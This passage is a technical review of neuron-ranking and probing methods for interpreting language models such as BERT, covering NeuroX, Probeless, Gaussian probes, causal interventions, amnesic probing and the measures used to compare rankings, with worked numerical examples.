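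Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, but the random labels have to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The likely shortcut there is a token's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls assigns random labels to positions instead of words.

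### The Gaussian and Probeless rankings

Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the method of the first NeuroX, ranks neurons by a linear probe's weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that such rankings depend too much on the correlations between neurons, their variance and the penalties used in training the probe. They preferred to choose neurons by performance, starting with the one that best predicts the concept on held-out data and then repeatedly adding whichever neuron improves the prediction most. With an ordinary probe this takes far too long, because each candidate set of neurons needs its own probe. Choosing the first of BERT's 768 neurons means training 768 probes, choosing the second takes 767 more, and a list of 50 takes over 37,000 in total.

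Their method needs only one round of training. For each label *v*, it describes the activations *h* with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which has a mean vector μ_*v* and a covariance matrix Σ_*v*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

p(*v* | *h*) = p(*v*) N(*h*; μ_*v*, Σ_*v*) / Σ_*v′* p(*v′*) N(*h*; μ_*v′*, Σ_*v′*)

where p(*v*) is the frequency of the label and the sum in the denominator runs over all labels. The useful property of a Gaussian is that one can get the distribution for any subset of neurons by keeping their entries in μ and Σ and deleting the rest. A single fit therefore supplies a probe for every possible subset.

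Suppose one neuron's activations average 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for present-tense verbs, with a variance of 1 in both cases, and that the tenses are equally common. For a verb with activation 0.5, the ratio of the past-tense density to the present-tense density is exp((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = exp(1) ≈ 2.7, so the probability of past tense is 2.7/3.7, or 73%.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages and found that, on average, 35 of 768 neurons were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property. Two neurons of multilingual BERT largely separated English past from present tense. The method has two weaknesses. Some neurons' activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and adding one neuron at a time can miss a better combination. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) proposed a different probe that also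 works with any subset of neurons after being trained once.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced a much simpler ranking, Probeless, which trains nothing. For each label *z*, it averages the activations of all words with that label to get a mean vector *q*(*z*). The score of neuron *j* is the sum of the differences between its means:

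*r*ⱼ = Σ |*q*ⱼ(*z*) − *q*ⱼ(*z′*)|, over all pairs of labels *z* and *z′*

A neuron that averages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three labels scores 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.6. One that averages 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.4.

The Probeless formula does not account for how much a neuron varies around its means. A neuron with means of 0 and 1 and hardly any variation is an excellent predictor, but Probeless ranks it below a very noisy neuron with means of 0 and 2. Probeless also gives the same score to two neurons that carry exactly the same signal, whereas the Gaussian method selects one and then gains nothing from adding the other. The Gaussian ranking is therefore better for finding a compact set of predictors, and Probeless is better for finding every neuron that varies with the concept.

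### Pitfall one: a good probe can hide a bad ranking

Before 2021, researchers typically tested each ranking with the same probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confounds the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a probe may do well with a poor ranking if it is strong, or badly with a good ranking if it is weak. They separated the two by testing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe.

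They used layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT and nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. With 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender (not every language has all of them), this gave 156 configurations. In each one they tested the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings, the reverse of each, and a random ranking, seven in total. The linear ranking differed slightly from NeuroX's because it sorted neurons by their average absolute weight across labels.

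In almost half of the configurations, the rankings performed as hoped. With either probe, every ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed ranking. In the other configurations, the choice of probe mattered more than the ranking. In some of these, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In the rest, the linear probe with neurons from a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons.

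Selectivity explains part of this. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe in every configuration, so it was memorising more. Memorisation helps most with part of speech, where many words belong to small closed classes such as pronouns. The Gaussian probe failed where few or none of the informative neurons had roughly Gaussian activations, and its accuracy there sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

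When each method is tested with its own probe, the comparison is therefore largely between the probes. With the probe held fixed, all three rankings generally beat random selection, so they contain information. The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. Probeless usually did worse than both.

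*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) later reported the same problem for part-of-speech information in BERT. A linear classifier reached 92% accuracy with 100 random neurons, and 95% to 98% with the top 100 neurons from each of four ranking methods. With 30 neurons, the gap was wider (81% against 91% to 95%), so small sets are a better test. The highest-scoring ranking came from the weights of another linear classifier, as one would expect if the test favours methods that resemble it.

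### Pitfall two: the model may not use what it encodes

In a second test, Antverg and Belinkov used no probes. They changed the top-ranked neurons in one layer's output, let the remaining layers run as usual, and looked at which word the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, where the language-processing library spaCy could identify the grammatical form of the predicted words.

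They compared ablation to zero with translation, in the geometric sense of shifting a point. Translation moves the selected neurons from the average for the word's current label *z* towards the average for another label *z′*:

*h*ⱼ ← *h*ⱼ + αⱼ (*q*ⱼ(*z′*) − *q*ⱼ(*z*))

The factor αⱼ equals a chosen strength β for the top-ranked neuron and shrinks towards zero further down the ranking. Bau and colleagues had set a neuron to the same value for every word, but the translation method shifts the neuron's values by the same amount, which keeps the differences between words.

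An intervention can cause a wrong prediction by removing only the intended attribute or by damaging the representation more generally. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted predictions with the correct lemma (the dictionary form of a word) but the wrong value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts as a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not.

The difference between the interventions was dramatic. For Spanish gender in layer 2, with the top 50 neurons of the Probeless ranking:

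| Intervention | Wrong word | Correct lemma, wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1% | 0% |
| Translation | 49% | 37% |

About three quarters of the errors after translation were of the intended kind, and the rest were damage to something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a single score that combines how completely an intervention changes the target property with how little else it changes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, because an intervention that does nothing would otherwise score well for leaving everything else intact.

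The order of the three rankings differed from before. The next table shows, for layer 12, the share of predictions with the correct lemma but the wrong value at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, and the number of neurons changed by then.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
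| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best at finding small sets of predictive neurons, was the worst at finding neurons that affect the output. Probeless was usually the best at this, often with far fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

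That conclusion seems right, but the test is biased towards Probeless. Translation shifts each neuron by the difference between its label means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so translation moves its top neurons furthest and its bottom neurons hardly at all. This is similar to the circularity of testing a ranking with the probe that produced it. The bias doesn't guarantee that Probeless does better, however. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well overall and much better for English tense in layer 7 (34% against 9%). In models trained on a single language, Probeless was ahead in most cases.

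Duplicate neurons may also contribute to the Gaussian ranking's poor results. If several neurons encode the same information, changing one leaves the original information in the others. The Gaussian method tends to leave those others out of its top ranks because they don't improve prediction.

### Why zeroing hundreds of neurons changed nothing

In most configurations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predictions. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and in some cases zeroing from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing from the top. When the model made errors, it mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation.

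It would be a mistake to infer that half the neurons in layer 2 are useless. There are several likelier explanations.

The first is that the task was easy. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, but these experiments left all words visible, so the model only had to reproduce a word in its input. An incomplete representation can be enough to pick out the right word.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example of redundancy, a representation (*y*, *y*) whose two coordinates contain the same value. Zeroing the first leaves (0, *y*), which still contains the information. The output changes if the rest of the model uses the first coordinate, but not if it uses only the second.

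Ablation, which sets activations to zero, is also a poor way to contradict a label. A neuron whose activation is already close to zero barely changes, whatever its role. Suppose another neuron averages 0.6 for feminine words and 0.2 for masculine ones, and has an activation of 0.7 at some feminine word. Ablation lowers the activation by 0.7, but hundreds of other neurons still indicate "feminine". With a factor of 8, the value of β that Antverg and Belinkov settled on, translation changes the activation to 0.7 + 8 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −2.5. This shift of 3.2 takes it far past the masculine average, and translation also shifts the other selected neurons in the masculine direction. The size of the shift probably explains part of translation's success, so comparing it with ablation doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right direction.

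A null result is therefore weak evidence when a tool tests importance by zeroing neurons, and a large effect can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 MLP neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size with deviations of about 0.1. Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the model depended on, rather than information about a particular capital.

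This didn't show up in comparisons with random neurons, the usual control, but it did in comparisons with values from other inputs, which are easy to make with toolkits that can overwrite activations. Yavuz also tested two-step questions by copying in activations from a question about the first step only, a form of activation patching. Changing a group of 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, each sufficient by itself. A list of top neurons may therefore be one of several that would produce the same effect.

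### Removing a property from the whole representation

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) avoided having to choose neurons. They reasoned that if a model uses a property to predict words, removing all information about that property from the representation should make the predictions worse.

The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the directions the probe relies on. It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. Since a direction can combine many neurons, the method can remove information that no single neuron carries.

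Deleting that many directions could damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage. The table shows results in percent for BERT's last layer, with all words visible.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
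|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information from the last layer doesn't hurt the model's predictions. The model may have used it in earlier layers. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, by contrast, does far more harm than removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much the model's predictions depend on it, though with six properties they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

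When the target word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing part-of-speech information mostly affected predictions of function words. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

The result for dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word) was never convincing, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 is nearly as destructive as removing the chosen ones. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, including the one on fine-grained parts of speech, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property.

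They then tried two gentler removal methods. The first, mean projection, removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average representation and the average for all other labels. Probeless ranks neurons by closely related differences. Removing 45 such directions for fine parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The second method, LEACE, lowered accuracy to 71%. BERT does appear to use parts of speech, but most of the original 82-point drop came from damage to other information.

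Removing too little is as risky as removing too much, and many studies delete only the one direction that a probe found. Jiang tested this on small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even. After the deletion, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the old one in every case checked, so the information was still there. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted, which would suggest they didn't need the information. But deleting up to 100 directions, stopping when probes failed or the limit was reached, removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Random deletions of the same size removed under 4%.

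Jiang's recommended check takes little compute and would also apply to neuron rankings. After zeroing the top neurons, researchers would train a new probe on the modified activations. If the new probe still predicts the concept, the ablation has not removed it, so unchanged output is not evidence that the model does not need the concept.

### Is the gap in the model or in the probe?

Later experiments have found that much larger models also encode information that they fail to use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly.

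*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight stages of training. Probes separated the two values of a target variable almost perfectly at every stage. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, and made the answers worse in four others. Xun deliberately used a weak intervention, a push along a single direction at one layer, so a stronger or differently chosen one might have succeeded.

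Researchers working with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a larger set of units called features, have found the same difference. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to patterns in the input from features that influence the output. In one example, amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" only made the model repeat "school". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients that link features to an answer were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect of changing those features, and in 21% to 50% of cases they had the wrong sign.

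The gap between information encoded and information used doesn't appear in every model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that changing activations along a probe's direction worked in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL, although the probes were informative in both.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers train their probes. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear regression probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. Although the probe trained without a penalty fit the birth years best, swapping values along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. An L2 penalty of the right strength reduced the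 error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained to change the output.

The formula for the probe's weights explains how this can happen. Along each principal component of the activations (directions chosen so that they don't correlate with each other), the weight is

*w* = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another hardly varies (variance 0.0001) and has a tiny, accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mainly on the direction that hardly varies. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues found that too strong a penalty made interventions less effective again, and they recommend choosing its strength by the effect of interventions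 instead of by prediction accuracy.

The same formula connects linear probes with Probeless. As the penalty grows, the variance in the denominator stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a concept with two labels, a neuron's covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between its two means. A linear regression probe with a very strong L2 penalty therefore ranks neurons in the same order as Probeless, and weaker penalties produce rankings between this one and the unpenalised one. NeuroX trains a logistic classifier, not a linear regression, so the numbers would differ, but a user who keeps its default of no penalty and judges importance by the weights risks the same distortion.

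## NeuroX as a Python library, 2023: from annotated text to competing rankings

Since different ranking methods put different neurons at the top, a researcher will usually want to try several on the same data. The first NeuroX application worked with only one machine translation library and had one method for labelled concepts. Dalvi and colleagues redesigned it as a Python library that offers several methods and can read any transformer in Hugging Face's collection. A typical use is finding the neurons that respond to numbers.

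### Extracting activations and merging subwords

The user supplies the name of a model and a text file with one sentence per line. The extractor runs each sentence through the model and saves the layer outputs. For BERT, this means 9,984 activations per word. At four bytes per activation, a million words take up about 40 gigabytes, so NeuroX can also store activations at half precision or save only selected layers.

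The extractor also merges the vectors of a word's fragments into one, and the choice of method can matter a lot, as "Mauritians" shows. With invented activations for one neuron in each model, the three merging options give:

| Model | Fragments | Activations | First | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ma, uri, tian, s | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | M, aur, it, ians | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

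The default uses only the last fragment, which makes the BERT neuron look inactive on this word and the GPT-2 neuron look strongly active, although their averages are the same. The default makes sense for GPT-2 because it processes text from left to right, so only the vector at "ians" can reflect the whole word. There is less reason to prefer the last fragment for BERT, which uses context from both directions.

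The extractor treats anything between two spaces as a word. "Good-looking" therefore counts as one word, although both models split it into "good", a hyphen and "looking". By default, the extractor gives it the vector at "looking". If a sentence ends in "1998.", BERT's vector for that word is the one at the full stop instead of the number. Users need to put spaces around punctuation before extraction to avoid this.

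The split can also depend on context. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of FlauBERT, a French model that splits "qu'" in two when another word follows but leaves it whole at the end of a sentence.

### Deciding what counts as a number

Users with an annotated corpus can load its labels from a file. For everyone else, NeuroX has a function called `annotate_data`, which marks each word as positive or negative according to a rule. The rule can be a list of words, a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or a Python function. Each choice amounts to a different definition of "number":

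| Word | Word list "one" to "ten" | Regular expression `^\d+$` (digits only) | Function: Python can convert it to a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | yes | no | no |
| 1998 | no | yes | yes |
| 14.24 | no | no | yes |
| 3,000 | no | no | no |

Every word that doesn't match the rule becomes a negative example. The digits-only rule labels "seven" and "14.24" as non-numbers, so a neuron that responds equally to all numbers will score worse than one that responds only to strings of digits. The user might then report a digit neuron as a "number neuron".

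These rules label each word regardless of context, so "one" gets the same label in "one house" and "no one". A probe can also learn these labels by memorising the words, so a good test set should contain numbers that don't occur in the training data.

The library then arranges the activations in a matrix with one row per word and one column per neuron. The user can also balance the data, which matters when a concept is rare. In the part-of-speech data that Fan and colleagues used in 2023, 1,935 of 40,137 words are numbers, so a probe that never predicts "number" would be right 95% of the time. To balance the data, the library randomly discards words that aren't numbers until the two groups are the same size. The same probe would then be right only half the time.

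Before ranking, the user can also remove redundant neurons. NeuroX groups neurons whose activations are highly correlated and keeps one randomly chosen neuron from each group. A "top neuron" in the resulting list therefore represents its whole group, and another run may select a different member.

### Training, ranking and evaluating

According to Dalvi and colleagues, every method in the library has at least three functions, whose names are the same across methods. `train_probe` takes the activations and labels and returns a probe, `evaluate_probe` measures the probe's performance on other data, and `get_neuron_ordering` returns the neurons in order of importance. For methods that don't train anything, `train_probe` only stores the data. A user should be able to switch methods by changing one word in the program.

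The documented functions are less uniform than this. NeuroX has the following:

| Method | Training | Evaluation | Input to `get_neuron_ordering` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | `train_logistic_regression_probe` | `evaluate_probe` | probe and list of labels |
| Gaussian | `train_probe` | `evaluate_probe` | probe and number of neurons |
| IoU | none | none | activations and labels |
| Probeless | none | none | activations and labels |

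Only the Gaussian method has all three functions under the names in the paper. `get_neuron_ordering` exists for all four methods, but its inputs differ between them, and for the linear probe it also returns a second list. That list marks where each new group of neurons begins, because the order within a group is arbitrary. Switching methods therefore means changing a few lines of code rather than one word, and code written from the paper alone will produce errors.

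To evaluate a ranking, the user can run the two classifier tests from the first NeuroX papers, which have the same weaknesses here.

### Looking at the number neurons

The last step is to check what the top neurons respond to. `get_top_words` returns the words that contribute most to the variance of a neuron's activations, and another function colours each word of a text blue for positive activation or red for negative. Dalvi and colleagues list the top words of several neurons, including two labelled "number" and one labelled "year". RoBERTa, in the first row, is a later version of BERT that was trained for longer.

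| Model and neuron (layer output) | Label | Top words |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, layer 2, neuron 254 | number | 23, 28, 7.567, 56, 43 |
| BERT, layer 5, neuron 618 | number | 360, 370, 712, 14.24, 550 |
| BERT, layer 2, neuron 343 | year | 1897, 1918, 1901, 1920, Alam |

"Number" is a plausible label for the first two neurons, but it may be too broad. The tag it comes from also covers spelled-out numbers such as "seven", and none of the ten words is spelled out. Four of the RoBERTa neuron's five words have two digits, and four of the BERT neuron's five have three. The neurons might respond to digits in general or to numbers of a certain length, and five words per neuron are too few to tell. A user could check this in a few minutes by colouring a text that contains "seven", "7", "77" and "777".

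The default merging also gives "14.24" the activation of only its last fragment, which might be "24". This is easy to overlook because the list shows the whole word.

### What carries over to other models

The ranking methods need only a matrix of numbers and a list of labels, so in principle they work on any network. Extracting the activations is harder. According to the NeuroX documentation, extraction currently works only with Hugging Face's transformers, and support for other toolkits is coming "soon". The paper's general extractor for PyTorch models doesn't appear in the documentation. A user who wants MLP activations may have to record them with another tool and save them in a format that NeuroX can load.

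Settings transfer between models less well than code does. A neuron's number in one model doesn't identify a matching neuron in another. The right activation threshold and penalty strength both depend on how large a model's activations usually are. Activation size matters for the penalty because a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect. Choosing these settings again for each model is safer than copying them from a paper on BERT.

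Control tasks are a more awkward case. Dalvi and colleagues write that NeuroX supports selectivity through a module called `data.control_task`. The repository's README, however, still has "Support for control tasks and computing metrics like selectivity" on its list of planned features. The documentation exists in several versions, and they differ:

- NeuroX's *API Reference*, on the project's own website, has no such module.
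- The "stable" version on the hosting site Read the Docs, which normally corresponds to the last release, doesn't have it either.
- The "latest" version, which normally follows the current code, does have it, along with its source code.

The module exists, but users who install the library the usual way, with `pip install neurox`, probably won't get it. Its source code only draws a random label for each word type, as Hewitt and Liang proposed. To get the selectivity, users still have to train and evaluate a second probe on these labels, which may be why the README still lists the feature as unfinished.

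With a two-label concept such as "number", a single random assignment of labels can be misleading. The module gives each word type the label "number" with the same probability as in the real data, say 5%. But if a very common word such as "the" gets that label, the share of positive examples rises sharply. Repeating the assignment several times and averaging the results would deal with this.

The paper also describes a ranking method called Mean Select and a module for comparing rankings, but neither appears in the documentation, including the latest version. Fan and colleagues published the code for their own comparison separately.

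### Lasso, Ridge, IoU and Mean Select

The 2023 papers describe four ways of ranking neurons besides elastic net, Probeless and the Gaussian method. In all four, *C* stands for the words with the concept, *n* for a neuron and *R*(*n*, *C*) for the neuron's score.

**Lasso and Ridge** train the same linear classifier as elastic net, but Lasso uses only its L1 penalty and Ridge only its L2 penalty:

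Lasso: L(θ) = −Σ log P(*c* | *z*) + λ₁ Σ|θ|

Ridge: L(θ) = −Σ log P(*c* | *z*) + λ₂ Σθ²

Here *z* is the vector of a word's activations and *c* is the word's correct label. A neuron's score is the absolute value of its weight, *R*(*n*, *C*) = |θ(*n*)|.

NeuroX's code takes the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas the Ridge formula uses the sum itself. For two weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.25 and the code gives 0.5. According to a comment in the code, this makes no difference to the result, given the scaling factor, but that is true only if the user adjusts λ₂ to match. A λ₂ of 0.01 copied from a paper will produce a different penalty in NeuroX and possibly a different ranking.

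**IoU** stands for "intersection over union". It treats a neuron as active on a word if its activation exceeds a threshold δ, and compares the active words with the words that have the concept:

*R*(*n*, *C*) = (words that are active and in *C*) / (words that are active or in *C*)

The score is 1 if the neuron is active on exactly the right words and 0 if it is active on none of them. Fan and colleagues adapted it from Mu and Andreas, who had used it to explain neurons in image classifiers, with a percentile of the neuron's activations as the threshold.

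The NeuroX function with this name ranks neurons by average precision instead of IoU, after setting all activations between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero. To calculate average precision, it sorts the words from highest to lowest activation, finds the share of words so far that have the concept at each word that has it, and averages these shares. This score is sensible, and arguably better than IoU because it doesn't need a cut-off between active and inactive words. But a user who cites the IoU formula for this function would be describing the wrong calculation.

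The function also overwrites the user's matrix when it zeroes the small activations. Anyone who then runs another method on that matrix will be using altered data, unless they made a copy before running IoU.

**Mean Select** was new in 2023. Fan and colleagues start from the idea that a neuron for a concept should be consistently high wherever the concept appears, so they divide the difference between two means by the neuron's range:

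*R*(*n*, *C*) = (mean over *C* − mean over all other words) / (maximum − minimum)

They take the maximum and minimum over the words in *C* only, so a neuron scores higher when its activations on those words are consistent, however much they vary on other words. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 on three numbers, and 0.00, 0.98 and 0.49 on three other words. The means differ by only 0.0133, but the range over the numbers is 0.01, so the score is 1.33. This is very high, even though the neuron is most active on a word that isn't a number.

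The methods also treat the sign of an activation differently. Lasso and Ridge use absolute weights, and the Probeless code in NeuroX uses absolute differences between means, although Fan and colleagues print that formula without the absolute value. IoU, average precision and Mean Select give high scores only for high activations. A neuron whose activation drops sharply at every number is as informative as one whose activation rises, but these three methods would rank it near the bottom. Layer outputs can be negative as well as positive, so such neurons are probably common.

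### Two neurons, four scores

A small example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Words 1 to 3 have the concept, and words 4 to 6 don't.

| Neuron | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With two labels, the *difference of means* is the Probeless score. Neuron A averages 0.6 on words with the concept and 0.1 on the others, a difference of 0.5. Neuron B averages 1.1 and 0.2, a difference of 0.9.

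In this IoU example, each neuron counts as active on the two words where its activation is highest. Neuron A is active on words 1 and 2, which both have the concept. Word 3 also has the concept, so the union is words 1 to 3 and the score is 2/3 = 0.67. Neuron B is active on words 1 and 4, and only word 1 has the concept. The union is words 1 to 4, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25.

Under Mean Select, neuron A's activations on words with the concept range from 0.1 to 0.9, so its score is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. Neuron B's activations on those words range from 0.1 to 3.0, which gives 0.9/2.9 = 0.31.

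NeuroX's IoU function uses *average precision* as its score. With ties counted together, A gets (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87 and B gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

| Score | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean Select | 0.63 | 0.31 | A |
| Average precision | 0.87 | 0.67 | A |

Neuron B scores higher than A only because of word 1. Without that word, B's difference of means falls from 0.9 to −0.05, while A's falls only from 0.5 to 0.35. A is clearly better at recognising the concept. A cut-off at 0.5 classifies five of the six words correctly with A, while the best cut-off for B gets only four right.

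B may still be interesting. If the concept is "number" and word 1 is "1998", B may be excellent at detecting years. Anyone who ranks by difference of means should look at the top words before accepting the label, or leave out one word at a time and check whether the neuron keeps its rank.

### Comparing rankings by agreement

If the scores disagree, a user needs a way to choose between them. The usual test is to train a classifier on the top neurons, but Fan and colleagues found that even random neurons do well on it, with 81% accuracy for 30 neurons and 92% for 100, where guessing would give 50%. A ranking also can't be checked against the correct one, because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones.

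They instead used voting theory to measure how far the methods agree, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, one layer and one concept at a time, using the top 10, 30 and 50 of each layer's 768 neurons.

The first measure, AvgOverlap, compares a method's top neurons with those of each other method. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are two such sets, their overlap is again an intersection over union, this time of neurons instead of words:

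*o*(*S*₁, *S*₂) = |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂| / |*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂|

AvgOverlap is the average of this value over all other methods. It ignores the order within the lists.

The second measure, NeuronVote, takes the order into account. Each method gives the most points to its first neuron, fewer to its second, and so on. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and NeuronVote is the overlap between a method's own list and this one. (The printed formula sorts the points in ascending order, which would put the least popular neurons first. The reverse must be intended.)

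Suppose three methods list their top three neurons as (a, b, c), (b, a, d) and (b, e, f), and a fourth lists (a, b, g). The fourth method's overlaps with the others, counted as shared neurons divided by neurons in the union, are 2/4, 2/4 and 1/5, so its AvgOverlap is 0.4. For NeuronVote, a neuron gets three points for each first place in the other three lists, two for each second and one for each third. This gives b eight points, a five and e two, so the consensus list is (b, a, e). The fourth method's overlap with this list is 2/4, so its NeuronVote is 0.5.

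For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over layers 1, 6 and 12, the results were:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agree with the others far more than a random list does, so none is selecting neurons arbitrarily. Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method, and say it scores highest in every layer and model. In the nine combinations they tabulate, it scores highest in eight for parts of speech, with elastic net slightly ahead in BERT's first layer, and in six for semantic tags.

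### Where the "over 60%" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, the methods "share over 60% of their rankings". It isn't obvious how this fits with average overlaps of at most 0.27.

Only a few of the fifteen possible pairs among the six methods overlap by more than 60%. Fan and colleagues name two: Probeless and elastic net (66%), and elastic net and Lasso (64%). Probeless and Lasso share 55%. Ridge shares at most 29% with any other method, Probeless and IoU share at most 30%, and the Gaussian method overlaps little with any of the others.

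The two figures also appear to use different scales. The formula for the pairwise comparison contains only the intersection, so the percentages are presumably shares of a list. Two lists of ten neurons with six in common share 60%. Their union contains fourteen neurons, so their AvgOverlap is 6/14 = 0.43. In general, a shared fraction *f* corresponds to an overlap of *f*/(2 − *f*), so 66% becomes 0.49.

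Together, these two points account for the gap. For Probeless, shares of 66%, 55%, 30% and 29% correspond to overlaps of 0.49, 0.38, 0.18 and 0.17. If it shares 10% with the Gaussian method (an assumption), that overlap is 0.05 and the average of all five is 0.25. This is close to the reported 0.269, though the check is rough because the figures come from different layers.

The abstract therefore overstates the agreement. A fairer summary is that Probeless, elastic net and Lasso select many of the same neurons, and the other three methods mostly don't. The 66% overlap is still impressive, because Probeless only compares averages while elastic net trains a classifier, and two random lists of 30 neurons would share about 4%.

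### Can the methods agree and be wrong?

Agreement between methods is good evidence if the methods are independent, just as witnesses are more convincing if they haven't talked to each other. Fan and colleagues argue that their measures don't simply reward similarity between methods. Probeless agrees with elastic net, which works differently, but not with IoU, which also works directly with activations.

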